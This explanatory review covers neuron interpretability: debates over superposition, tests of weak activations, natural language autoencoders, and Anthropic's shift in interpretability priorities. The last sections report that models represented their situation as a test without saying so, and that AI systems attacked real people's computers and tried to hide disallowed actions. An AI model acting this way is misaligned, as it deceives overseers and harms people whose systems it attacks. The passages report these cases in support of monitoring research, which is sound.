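In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who had first described superposition in image models, argued that they had been wrong. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had found the car circuit in *Zoom In* with Olah in 2019. Cammarata wrote that no later neuron reads a car from the combination of dog neurons, and that nobody seems to have published a second example.

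Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping the data and the number of parameters the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. Smaller networks used broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. The superposition hypothesis instead suggests that smaller networks would combine unrelated things in one neuron.

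Cammarata thinks that most neurons that look polysemantic started with one meaning and picked up related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had combined unrelated things. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and another 7% had two related functions. Mixture-of-experts models looked much the same as ordinary ones, with no sign of the advantage Elhage and colleagues had expected.

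Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and how far one looks into weak activations. Weak activations are a real difficulty for this argument. Elhage and colleagues' networks for computing absolute values used superposition, and many of their neurons responded mainly to one feature when strongly active and to several others when weakly active.

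A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), tested whether weak activations matter. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, chosen separately for each input, raised the loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish a passage that activated the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. They still found some neurons that were truly polysemantic.

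The figure of 92.2% came from one model, and others need more of their neurons. Later that November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in Goodfire's test. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Explaining a single token in a large model could therefore still involve a huge number of neurons, even if each is easy to understand. Goodfire's test also left alone a group of always-on neurons, which makes its model look somewhat sparser than it is.

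*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Jasmine Shone of Anthropic's Fellows programme and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic, examined how neurons affect a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is better evidence against shared neurons than a list of inputs would be, because in the toy networks that computed absolute values, a shared neuron causes interference by adding to the outputs of all its features whenever it fires.

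Neurons were also fairly useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but better than searching for keywords or similar text. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

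If these results hold up, they undermine the main reason for training sparse autoencoders, the claim that neurons are hopeless to interpret, but they don't show that language models have no superposition. All the layers of a language model read from and add to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, this list has 4,096 dimensions, and about 459,000 neurons write to it, each in its own direction. Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, there would be 112 times as many directions as dimensions, so the directions would have to overlap. The connections between neurons in different layers would be subject to the same kind of interference that Olah and colleagues described.

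### A change of aim

Some of Anthropic's newer work no longer tries to list features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) replaced the autoencoder's sparse list with ordinary text. One language model describes a set of activations, another tries to rebuild the activations from the description, and training rewards the pair for accuracy. The descriptions helped researchers check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and revealed cases where the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

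Descriptions of activations are easier to use than millions of features, but they can't replace a full list of features because each one covers only the activations someone chose to look at. Training also doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true or understandable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey announced a broader change. The team's main goal had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

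Part of the reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to get, while translating activations into text was going well. But Lindsey also gave reasons unrelated to whether superposition can be solved. AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, and someone had to find out why. Models were also doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading what a model writes might soon reveal less about what it is doing.

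Anthropic has therefore changed its aim without solving the original problem or showing that it can't be solved. Google DeepMind's change a year earlier followed more directly from the poor results of sparse autoencoders, but those results were on particular tasks, and researchers have not abandoned the method. In June 2026, members of Anthropic's Fellows programme were still developing a version that averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation. Anthropic now bases monitors for its own models on tools that translate activations into text, though Lindsey's team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.
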